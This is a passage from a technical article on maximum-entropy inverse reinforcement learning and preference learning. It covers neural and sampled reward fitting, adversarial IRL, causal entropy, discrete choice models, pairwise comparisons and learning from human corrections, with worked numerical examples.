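where T is the environment's own transition probability and r is the reward for the step. In words, this is everything that could come before, times the step, times everything that could come after. When demonstrations differ in length, the computing time grows with the square of the longest one. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by adding a dummy state with zero reward, in which short trajectories wait until the longest has finished. The time then grows only in proportion to the length, and on an 8-by-8 grid the program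 ran about 100 times faster.

Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a small grid world with random transitions. With 50 demonstrations, the policy that was optimal for the learned reward fell short of the true optimum by a total of 55 over all states with the exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 version and 597 with the 2010 version. The exact algorithm still had some error because about 18% of the demonstrations failed to reach the goal despite following an optimal policy. When they removed the failed demonstrations, the error disappeared.

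They also fitted taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, on a map of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a shortest-path rule, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule and about as badly as random weights. Moves on the Porto map are deterministic, so random transitions can't explain the gap, but the model's random starting point or the varying trip lengths might contribute to it. In the original Pittsburgh study, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a restricted class of sensible paths and predicted each trip from its known start and end. The Porto results are therefore better evidence against the algorithm as printed than against the original study's results.

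### Neural-network rewards

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduces a test called *Binaryworld*, in which every cell of a grid is red or blue. A cell is good if exactly four of the nine cells in and around it are blue, bad if exactly five are, and neutral otherwise. No set of nine weights, one for each of these cells, gives those scores.

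Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a state's features and returns its reward. Hardly anything else in the algorithm changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for a network parameter θ is

∂ℓ/∂θ = Σₛ (D_obs(s) − D(s)) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

where D_obs(s) is the average number of visits to s in the demonstrations. The two passes supply the difference in visits, and backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, supplies the rest. With a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂θ is just the feature, and the old gradient returns.

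The network reconstructed the reward accurately on Binaryworld, where the linear model failed. On an older benchmark, it needed more demonstrations to match a rival non-linear method. A program generated all of the demonstrations by following the optimal policy but taking 30% of its actions at random.

With a neural-network reward, the model no longer has to match the demonstrated feature averages exactly. Gleave and Toyer note that a non-linear reward keeps the maximum-likelihood justification but loses the one based on feature expectations. If the network's final layer is linear, the averages of that layer's inputs must still agree between model and data wherever the gradient is zero. But the network learns those inputs during training, so nobody knows in advance what they measure. The averages of motorway miles and turns may not agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal reward no longer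 applies. The log-likelihood may also have more than one peak, and there is no longer one weight per feature to read as a preference.

### Estimating the normalising constant from samples

The network still needs both passes at every update, and these require a complete map with known transitions. A robot arm has no such map. Its joint angles vary continuously, and nobody can write down exactly how a plate will behave when it touches a rack. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated the normalising constant from M sampled trajectories:

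Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

where q(τⱼ) is the probability with which the sampler produces trajectory τⱼ. Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the sampler produces too often. For the three left-turn routes at a weight of −1, a sampler that picks each route a third of the time obtains 3, 1.104 or 0.406, which average to the exact answer, 1.503.

Any sampler will work for three routes, but almost every random movement of a robot arm drops the plate, and the few movements that dominate the sum may never be sampled. The ideal sampler would draw trajectories in proportion to exp(r(τ)), but that distribution is the unknown model itself. Finn and colleagues approximate this sampler in stages. They improve the robot's policy a little under the current reward, use its movements as samples, update the reward with all the samples so far, and repeat.

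Estimating the normalising constant Z from small batches has, in practice, required including the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise the fit can raise the reward of the demonstrated movements without limit, because the samples contain nothing like them and the estimate of Z doesn't grow to offset the increase.

Finn and colleagues taught a two-armed robot to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each task. An earlier method with a fixed sampler never placed the plate and poured successfully in 10% of attempts. Guided cost learning placed the plate every time and poured successfully in 84.7% of attempts. But when they used the finished pouring reward to train a new policy for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. They conclude that the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping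 the policy and discarding the reward. That is sensible if the goal is only to perform the task, but it discards the reward that preference learning aims to recover.

The gradient is still observed minus expected, but this method estimates the expected part from samples, so any match is only as good as those samples. Finn and colleagues also added penalties that favour a reward that changes at a steady rate and rises along each demonstration, so the penalties partly determine the shape of the learned reward.

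### Adversarial training

Another way to avoid the normalising constant is to train a classifier. A generative adversarial network pairs a generator, which produces examples, with a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Finn and others had shown theoretically that a discriminator of a particular form, applied to whole trajectories, solves the maximum-entropy problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented this method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but it failed on all but the simplest task because a classifier applied to whole trajectories overfits easily.

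Their own method judges one state and action at a time. The discriminator's estimate that a human or other expert produced the action is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where f is a learned function and π is the current policy. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy, with log D − log(1 − D) as the policy's reward. This reward simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), so the policy pursues f and gets a bonus for unpredictability, as in the maximum-entropy model. If training succeeds, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. D is then ½ everywhere, and f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action a.

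That result is a disappointing reward, because it amounts to "do what the expert did here". The underlying difficulty is an ambiguity that Ng, Harada and Russell identified in 1999. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step leaves the best policy unchanged, so behaviour in one environment cannot reveal whether such a term is present. In a different environment the extra term can become misleading. Fu and colleagues give it a place of its own by writing f as

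f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They then keep g, which depends only on the state, and discard h. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if each action has a certain outcome, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment satisfies a condition on how its states connect. Gleave and Toyer explain that a grid where every move leads to a neighbouring square fails this condition, because if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, the black and white squares never become linked. The grid meets the condition if the agent can also stay put. They could not establish whether the standard robot benchmarks meet it.

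Fu and colleagues tested the idea by changing the environment after learning the reward. A simulated four-legged robot first learned from demonstrations how to run, and then they shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on g learned to crawl on the other two and scored 130, against 316 for one trained on the true reward. A policy transferred from generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method that recovers no reward, scored −59. When the environment stayed the same, however, restricting the reward to states lowered performance. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

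If adversarial training converges, the learned policy is in principle identical to the expert's, so it matches the expert's average for every feature, not only the chosen ones. Gleave and Toyer stress that the theory does not guarantee convergence. They also warn about how programs handle the end of an episode. In a simulated hopping task, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour, so success on that task may show nothing about the learned reward.

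### Recent practice

Those extensions are now about a decade old, and work from 2026 still relies on the original likelihood. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted it to people walking round a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Their 15 features are the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. They compared a linear reward, a neural network, and rewards that fall with the squared distance between a state's features and a learned point:

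r(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)²

With Euclidean distance, this is close to the 2008 model. Expanding the square gives θ·φ(s), a term that is the same for every state, and −½‖φ(s)‖², which contains no parameters and so acts as a base distribution. For walks of equal length, fitting θ still matches the feature averages. With distance in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and fitting θ no longer matches the averages.

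The more strongly curved of two hyperbolic versions predicted the walks best, with 15 parameters against the neural network's 1,601. Rusu and colleagues had only 26 walks and used 18 for training and 4 for testing. Four test walks are too few to rank the models with confidence, but the study still illustrates why reward functions with few parameters remain attractive when there is little demonstrated behaviour to learn from.

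At the industrial end, He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the preferences of fraudsters from payment records at Ant International, a payment company. They combined the old linear reward with the newer sampling. A feature might record that the fraudster switched cards but kept the same device after the system rejected a payment. A policy network generates continuations of real payment histories, and the weights change to minimise

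w · (μ_policy − μ_fraudster) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the two μ are feature averages. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats. The company uses the generated sequences to train its fraud detectors, and analysts use the weights to find suspicious stretches in real histories.

He and colleagues chose linear weights to keep each feature's contribution visible, but matching is again only approximate. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives μ_fraudster − μ_policy = λw. So unless a weight hits the cap that He and colleagues impose, a large weight means that a large gap remains between the fraudster's average for that feature and the policy's. The possible payments are too numerous to list, so the policy chooses from a short list of candidates, some drawn from past fraud and some random. The weights therefore depend on how the programmers drew up that list, just as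 the Pittsburgh weights depended on which paths counted as reasonably good.

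## What changes when the environment is random?

In the Pittsburgh road model, a driver who turns left always ends up on the street to the left. Real choices often have uncertain results, and the exponential formula for whole trajectories then gives strange answers. Suppose a driver can take the ring road, with a reward of 0, or a tunnel, with a reward of +2 when clear and −2 when jammed. The tunnel is clear on half of all days, and the driver doesn't find out until inside, so both routes have an expected reward of 0.

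The formula multiplies the probability of a trajectory's chance events by exp(reward). The ring road gets a weight of 1, and the tunnel gets

½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76

The probability of the tunnel is therefore 3.76/4.76, or 0.79. A driver with no reason to prefer the tunnel should, according to the formula, take it on about four days in five. The larger the stakes, the worse the distortion:

| Tunnel reward | Probability of taking the tunnel | Share of tunnel trips that are clear, under the formula |
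|---|---|---|
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.53 | 73% |
| +2 or −2 | 0.79 | 98% |
| +5 or −5 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |

The last column shows where the extra probability comes from. Almost all of the tunnel's weight comes from the clear trips, as if the driver could choose the traffic.

### Where the approximation came from

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues started from a more careful idea. They fixed in advance what every action would lead to, which makes the environment deterministic, then applied the exponential formula in each such world and averaged over the worlds. In the tunnel example, which has two worlds, the driver takes the tunnel with probability 0.88 on clear days and 0.12 on jammed days, which averages to 0.5. That average is right, but the calculation describes a driver who knows whether the tunnel is jammed before setting out.

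Larger problems have too many worlds to average over. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that chance has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant is the same in every world. In the tunnel example, the two constants are 8.39 and 1.14. Treating them as equal gives the clear days too much influence and raises the probability of taking the tunnel from 0.5 to 0.79.

Snoswell and colleagues call this derivation heuristic and offer a rigorous one. They prove that, of all the distributions that match the feature averages, the formula gives the one closest in relative entropy to a base distribution set by the environment's own dynamics. The proof doesn't make the formula realistic, because relative entropy penalizes departures from the true odds without ruling them out.

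Gleave and Toyer point out that the formula can penalize risk very little. It subtracts only log 2, or 0.69, from the reward of an outcome with probability ½, however terrible the alternative. In their example, a sure path reaches a reward of 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a reward of −100. With a discount factor of 0.2, the formula gives the shortcut a probability of 53%, although its expected reward is −49.5 and the sure path's is 0.2.

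### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, held the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the policy vary. They also changed the kind of entropy. Causal entropy measures the randomness of each action given what the person has seen and done so far:

H(A‖S) = E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* that "causal" means an action may depend on past states but not on future ones. They extend the principle to large populations in which each person responds to what the crowd does.

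A driver who splits evenly between the ring road and the tunnel has a causal entropy of log 2. The entropy of actions given the complete sequence of states is zero, because the states reveal the route: a car that met a jam in the tunnel must have taken the tunnel. The entropy of whole trajectories is too high, because it also counts chance. Gleave and Toyer show that it equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the chance events. With no features, maximising it would send the driver through the tunnel two times in three, because a tunnel trip can end in two ways.

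### The soft Bellman equations

The optimisation problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the observed feature averages. As in the deterministic case, Lagrange multipliers turn the constraints into a weighted sum of features. For given weights w, the policy must then maximise

E[ Σₜ ( w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Here the features add up over steps and the environment is Markov, so the policy needs only the current state and, if there is a deadline, the time.

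The solution works backwards from the last step. In state s, let Q(s, a) be the reward w·φ(s, a) of the final action. The policy must maximise the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a | s), which is the maximum-entropy problem for a single choice. Its solution is proportional to exp(Q), and substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). Call that value V(s). One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward plus the average V of the states it may lead to. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

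Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s))

where T is the environment's transition probability. When the task has no fixed end, a discount factor γ multiplies the sum in the first equation. The equations are "soft" because the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines optimal behaviour, has the maximum of Q in place of log Σ exp(Q). The two are nearly equal when one action is far better than the rest.

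For the tunnel, Q is ½(2) + ½(−2) = 0, the same as for the ring road, so each has a probability of 0.5. The earlier formula would put log Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)) in the first equation, which gives the tunnel a value of log 3.76, or 1.32. The two formulas differ only in whether they average over chance before or after taking the exponential.

The two versions agree when every action has one certain result, because there are no outcomes to average over, so the Pittsburgh model is the same under both. In this case, exp(V(s)) is the normalising constant Z(s) from the backward pass over the road network. The probability of a route is the product of exp(r + V(s′) − V(s)) over its steps. The intermediate values cancel, leaving exp(total reward) divided by Z at the start.

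The causal model can still describe a driver who enjoys risk. If clear and jammed tunnels have separate weights, a driver who takes the tunnel 79% of the time gets weights that average 1.32. The taste for risk then appears in that driver's weights, whereas it is built into the earlier formula for everyone.

### Fitting the weights

The gradient is still the observed feature averages minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer derive it from the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, to which each step contributes Q − V. If the demonstrated transitions follow T, the intermediate values of V cancel on average, leaving the total reward minus V at the start. The derivative of that starting value is the model's expected feature total, which the forward pass computes as before, using the true transition probabilities.

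The choice of model can change the fitted weights a great deal. Suppose the tunnel now pays +3 or −1 with equal probability, the ring road pays 0, and the reward is w times the payoff. A driver who follows the causal model with w = 1 takes the tunnel on 73% of days and earns 0.73 a day on average. Three methods can reproduce that average:

| Method | Fitted weight | Days in the tunnel | Tunnel trips that are clear |
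|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 1.00 | 73% | 50% |
| Algorithm published in 2008 | 0.53 | 73% | 50% |
| Exact whole-trajectory formula | 0.10 | 53% | 60% |

The exact formula attributes part of the driver's earnings to luck the driver did not have, so it needs only a tenth of the true weight. The published algorithm does not change the odds but still overvalues the tunnel, and it needs about half the true weight.

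Luck in the observed outcomes causes another problem in small samples. Suppose the driver takes this tunnel on seven days out of ten and finds it clear on five of the seven. The average payoff is 1.3 a day, but even a driver who always takes the tunnel can expect only 1, so no weight can match the observed average. Replacing each observed outcome with the average over all the outcomes that could have followed the same action fixes this. The target becomes 0.7, and the fitted weight is 0.85. Ziebart and colleagues note in the 2010 paper that the constraints can be met when both sides use the known transition probabilities in this way.

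They also prove a version of the forecasting guarantee. Given the feature averages and the transition probabilities, the causal model has the smallest worst-case log loss of any method that predicts each action from what has happened so far. The guarantee does not hold for models that maximise another kind of entropy and then average over future chance events.

Their simulated experiments support the change. In one, three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. The causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better than the earlier approach across six settings. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the earlier model's weaker predictions to its agents, which in effect accept a penalty to ignore chance. The simulated agents followed optimal policies for randomly chosen planning horizons, so the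 result doesn't depend on data generated by the causal model itself, but it also doesn't show how people respond to chance.

### Acting on a known reward

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning uses the same equations for a different purpose, to find a good policy when the reward is known. It adds a bonus of σ times the policy's entropy at each step, which divides every Q by σ in the formula for the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one such method, the soft Q-learning of Haarnoja and colleagues (2017). The bonus keeps the agent trying every action. As σ approaches 0, the agent settles on the best action, and as σ grows, its choices become closer to uniformly random.

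In inverse reinforcement learning, that calculation is only one step in each update of the weights. The policy's randomness has to match the randomness in the person's behavior, so the learner cannot choose it for convenience. With σ fixed at 1, the learner infers larger weights for a more consistent person, so the scale of the reward depends on the person's consistency.

A machine acting on the fitted reward can follow the soft policy, which imitates the demonstrator's variation, or the ordinary optimal policy, which discards it. In a simulated helicopter task, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the causal model to five deliberately imperfect attempts at hovering. The optimal controller for the fitted reward did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true reward. Discarding the variation made sense there because the researchers had added the noise themselves.

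### Randomness as unseen tastes

Economists had arrived at the same equations two decades earlier. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to sequences of choices. The extended models are now called dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the person always picks the best action, and the choices look random only because the person knows something the observer does not.

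Suppose each action a has a reward r(s, a) that the observer can model, plus a taste ε(a) that only the person sees. The tastes are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale σ, with fresh draws at every step. The person picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Then

probability of a = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

expected value of the best action = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

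With σ = 1, these are the soft policy and the soft value V. Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic". The entropy term is the person's average taste for the action they pick. On the occasions when they pick action a, their taste for it averages −σ log π(a | s), and averaging this over all choices gives σ times the entropy. The driver who splits evenly between the ring road and the tunnel gains 0.69 on average by picking whichever route suits the day.

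The match depends on restrictive assumptions, which Rawat and Rust say are made largely to keep the computation manageable. Normally distributed tastes would not give these simple formulas. Independent draws also rule out a lasting dislike of tunnels unless the reward includes it. Tastes for two nearly identical lanes are unlikely to be independent, so the economic model gives no good reason to count the lanes as two full options.

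### What the weights mean under each reading

Rawat and Rust contrast this account with the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, where entropy represents a direct preference for mixing actions. They find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. Gleave and Toyer interpret the entropy bonus as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. All these accounts can produce the same choice probabilities, but they imply different things about what is good for the person.

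Take a driver at a junction who can go straight on, with a reward of 0, or turn left, with a reward of −1, and who turns left 27% of the time. A city might close the left turn, or a navigation system might choose for the driver by drawing at random with the same frequencies. The value to the driver depends on why the choices vary:

| Reason for the variation | Driver chooses | Left turn closed | System draws at random |
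|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tastes | 0.31 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Mistakes | −0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Liking for variety | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

The last row assumes that the driver doesn't mind who does the randomising. The fitted weight on left turns is −1 in every row, but closing the turn hurts a driver who had good reasons for using it and helps one who used it by mistake. If the driver's choices vary because of tastes the observer can't see, the weights describe only the part of the driver's preferences that the observer can model, and a system that always maximises the weighted sum will sometimes overrule a sensible choice.

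Interpreting random choices as mistakes also fits the soft equations poorly. They give the junction a value of 0.31, more than the best available reward of 0, which makes a driver more likely to head for it. That is reasonable for a driver who expects to have a use for either turn, but one who expects to make mistakes there should value the junction at −0.27. Rawat and Rust note that an earlier Bayesian method, which uses the ordinary optimal Q in the same choice formula, treats random choice as optimisation error. Drivers in that method make mistakes at each junction but plan as though they will make none later.

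Economists care about the distinction because they use fitted preferences to judge policies. Rawat and Rust cite researchers who modelled the Danish car market and estimated consumers' preferences under the country's long-standing, very high taxes on new cars. The researchers then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions. When economists measure such benefits with a discrete choice model, they count the unseen tastes as part of what people gain or lose.

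Both fields usually assume that people know the true odds, which economists call having rational expectations. If a driver with w = 1 believes the tunnel, which pays +3 or −1, is clear on 70% of days instead of the true 50%, the driver expects 1.8 from it and takes it 86% of the time. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the true odds will infer a weight of 1.8 and mistake optimism for a stronger preference. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs instead. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could treat the reward as known and infer the players' beliefs about where to serve. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' suboptimal play.

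## How do choices and corrections fit the same model?

A driver picks one route out of all the routes the map allows. Someone who reads two answers and picks the better one chooses from a list of two. The exponential formula covers both cases, and the only difference is which options the normalising constant sums over. For a list of options O,

P(x | O) = exp(w·f(x)) / Σ exp(w·f(x′)), with the sum over all x′ in O

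This is the logit model. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between their features matters:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(f(A) − f(B))))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the two-option model to a 1928 paper by Zermelo on rating chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

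### The same derivation, one list at a time

Suppose a person makes N choices, each from its own list Oₙ, and let xₙ be the option chosen from list n. The problem is to find choice probabilities pₙ(x) with the highest total entropy that satisfy

Σₙ Σₓ pₙ(x) f(x) = Σₙ f(xₙ)

so that the expected features of the choices add up to the observed ones. Lagrange multipliers again give log pₙ(x) = w·f(x) + constant. The constant differs between lists, because the probabilities in each list must add up to one, but the weights are the same throughout. The result is the logit model.

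Maximum likelihood again leads to the same weights. The average log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = (1/N) Σₙ [ w·f(xₙ) − log Σₓ exp(w·f(x)) ]

and its gradient is the chosen features minus the expected features:

∂ℓ/∂w = (1/N) Σₙ [ f(xₙ) − Σₓ pₙ(x) f(x) ]

When the gradient is zero, the model's choices from these lists have the same average features as the person's, so by Abbeel and Ng's argument they also earn the same average reward. This guarantee covers only the lists in the data, not a system that uses the fitted weights to search through all possible answers.

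In sport, a player's identity may be their only feature. The matching condition requires each player's expected number of wins to equal their actual number. Hamilton and colleagues report a defence of this condition, which is that nobody could claim from the results alone that a team should have expected to win more games than it did. They reply that this overlooks the luck in a short record. A player who has won all three of their games gets an infinite rating, because their expected number of wins is three only if they are certain to win every game.

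### One comparison, step by step

Suppose answer A scores 4 for humour and 1 for detail, answer B scores 2 and 3, and the current weights are 0.5 on humour and 0.2 on detail.

| | Humour | Detail | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.646 |
| Answer B | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.354 |
| Expected features | 3.291 | 1.709 | | |

If the person chooses A, the gradient is 4 − 3.291 = 0.709 for humour and 1 − 1.709 = −0.709 for detail. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights and predictions are:

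| Person chooses | Humour weight | Detail weight | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.571 | 0.129 | 0.708 |
| B | 0.371 | 0.329 | 0.521 |

Choosing B moves the weights almost twice as far, because the model gave it a lower probability. Elo ratings in chess are updated the same way. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes the updates as gradient steps on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, taken one game at a time.

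The two weights add up to 0.7 before and after either choice. A has 2 more points of humour than B and 2 fewer of detail, so the comparison can provide evidence only about the difference between the two weights. Even repeated choices provide no evidence about whether the person likes both qualities or neither.

### Longer lists and consistent odds

Adding an answer C with humour 3 and detail 4, which has a reward of 2.3, changes the probabilities to 0.377 for A, 0.207 for B and 0.416 for C. A is still 1.82 times as likely as B. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce made it an axiom that adding an option leaves such ratios unchanged, and Hamilton and colleagues show that this axiom implies the logit formula for lists of any length. The axiom fails when the new option nearly duplicates an old one, as with two lanes of the same road.

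The model also implies that odds multiply, which can be checked against data. If the odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1 and the odds of choosing B over C are 3 to 1, the odds of choosing A over C must be 6 to 1. The Paris example from Procaccia and colleagues breaks this rule. The results for romance against art and for art against food imply that romance should beat food 82% of the time, but in the example it does so only 60% of the time.

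When each option's only feature is its identity, the fitted ratings can't reveal circular preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each option has one win, and would still have one if all three results were reversed, so all three options get equal ratings in both cases.

A good fit to pairwise choices is only weak evidence for the exponential formula. Hamilton and colleagues report that Louis Thurstone's rival model, which gives each option a normally distributed error, usually gives a very similar fit. They also note that Luce doubted whether the principle of maximum entropy applies to human choice at all.

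### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

A comparison takes much less computation to process than a demonstration because its normalising constant has only two terms, so the learner doesn't need to enumerate or sample trajectories. The person doesn't have to be able to perform the task, and the learner knows exactly which options they considered.

A comparison reveals less about the reward than a demonstration does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room with a rug. A person who prefers a path round the rug to one across it rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so the choice provides no evidence about it. A demonstration also provides evidence about the goal, because the person could have walked somewhere else.

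In simulations on 25-by-25 grids, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stalled, while comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed it down more precisely. Using both was fast early on and precise by the end. The simulated people never made mistakes, and demonstrations took them no more effort than comparisons, so the results measure how much each kind of feedback reveals about the reward, not how much human time it takes.

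With enough comparisons, the restriction to short lists matters less. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a person has an implicit preference distribution over all answers and chooses between two answers in proportion to their probabilities. It proves that if every pair has some chance of appearing, the best-fitting reward is the logarithm of that distribution plus a constant. In the paper's test, a small neural network trained on 32,768 simulated comparisons recovered a two-peaked distribution over the numbers from −10 to 10.

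So comparisons can recover an exponential distribution over all answers without anyone computing its normalising constant. This distribution may differ from the one demonstrations would give, because a person may reliably prefer answers they would never write themselves.

### Feedback as a choice from an implied list

Jeon and colleagues extend the choice model to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. The modeller has to specify a list C of things the person could have done, and a rule ψ that translates each into a trajectory whose reward the learner can evaluate. Then

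P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), with the sum over all c′ in C

Here β measures how consistently the person picks better options. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the maximum-entropy model of someone whose choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. In the example with answers A and B, a person who falls short by 0.1 must choose A five times in six, which gives a β of 2.7.

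| What the person does | Implied list | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or completes its plan |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any trajectory that complies, with equal probability |
| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise or scold | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
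| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |

The list adds information beyond an instruction's literal meaning. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said that, so the instruction is evidence that they want the robot to move.

To combine several signals, the learner multiplies their probabilities, each with its own β. This assumes the signals are independent once the reward is known. Jeon and colleagues point out that it ignores the person's choice of which kind of signal to give. For example, a person who switches the robot off has also decided against a gentle push.

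### When the list is wrong

Suppose a robot carries a cup past a laptop, and a person pushes its arm 5 centimetres further away, as far as they can reach. The learner assumes the person could have pushed it 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 centimetres. Someone indifferent to distance would average 10, so matching the observed 5 requires a negative weight on distance, −0.11 per centimetre with β at 1. The learner concludes that the person wants the cup close to the laptop. If it had used the correct options, 0 or 5 centimetres, the same push would be evidence that the person wants the cup further away. The translation rule can also be wrong, for instance if the person meant to change the arm's position only at that moment but the learner bends the whole path.

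*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across grids with lava. Each person gave the best path on their own list, while the learner assumed a different list. The study measured the damage as regret, which is the reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list.

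| Who has the best path on their list | Error in the learner's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and learner | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Person and learner | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Person and learner | Both errors | −0.001 |
| Learner only | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| Learner only | Both errors | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The mean in the last row was high because of a few very large regrets, the largest being 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst path on the learner's list, and the learner then infers the opposite of the truth.

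Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner err towards a long list of options. That fits their average results, but they drew most of the lists at random, and real people miss options for systematic reasons. In both the peanut and laptop examples, the learner's list is too long and leads it to the wrong conclusion.

### Taking over from a robot

A person who supervises a robot can take control when they dislike what it is doing. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, use these interventions to adjust a policy that already works fairly well. They write the person's reward as

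r_person = r + w·f

where r is the unknown reward behind the existing policy and w·f is the part the policy lacks. Their method, MEReQ, fits only w. The gradient is the feature total over the stretches the person controlled, minus the total expected from the current policy over the same number of steps. It never needs to know r, because the logarithms of the existing policy's action probabilities already reflect it. The existing policy thus acts as a base distribution.

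A person supervising a robot chooses from two implied lists of options. During a takeover, they choose among all the ways they could control the robot. At every other moment, they choose between taking over and letting it continue. MEReQ treats most of each uninterrupted stretch as approved behaviour but leaves out the last part before a takeover, when the person was presumably becoming dissatisfied.

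Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where the car should keep to the right-hand lane, and on a robot arm that should push a wine bottle near its base. They counted how many time steps of expert control it took for interventions to fall below 5% of the time.

| Task and expert | MEReQ | Ordinary maximum entropy, starting from the existing policy | Ordinary maximum entropy, starting from a random policy |
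|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human | 423 | 564 | 879 |

The advantage on the highway is large. The human result for the bottle is less certain, because each method had only three trials and the margins of error for 423 and 564 just touch. The people were following instructions about lanes and bottles, so the experiments tested whether MEReQ could recover an assigned preference. The modeller had to supply the features on which the person and the policy might differ.

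Treating silence as approval reduced the simulated expert's work on the bottle task from 3,338 steps to 2,342. It didn't help on the highway task, where the version without this assumption needed 1,990 steps. The assumption fails when the person is distracted or slow to react, because the learner then counts behaviour the person never noticed as behaviour they liked.

The situations in which people take over may also bias the fitted weights. MEReQ estimates the expected features from complete simulated runs rather than from runs that start at the moment of takeover, so if a person takes over mostly in heavy traffic, the traffic itself can affect the weights.

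### The state of a room

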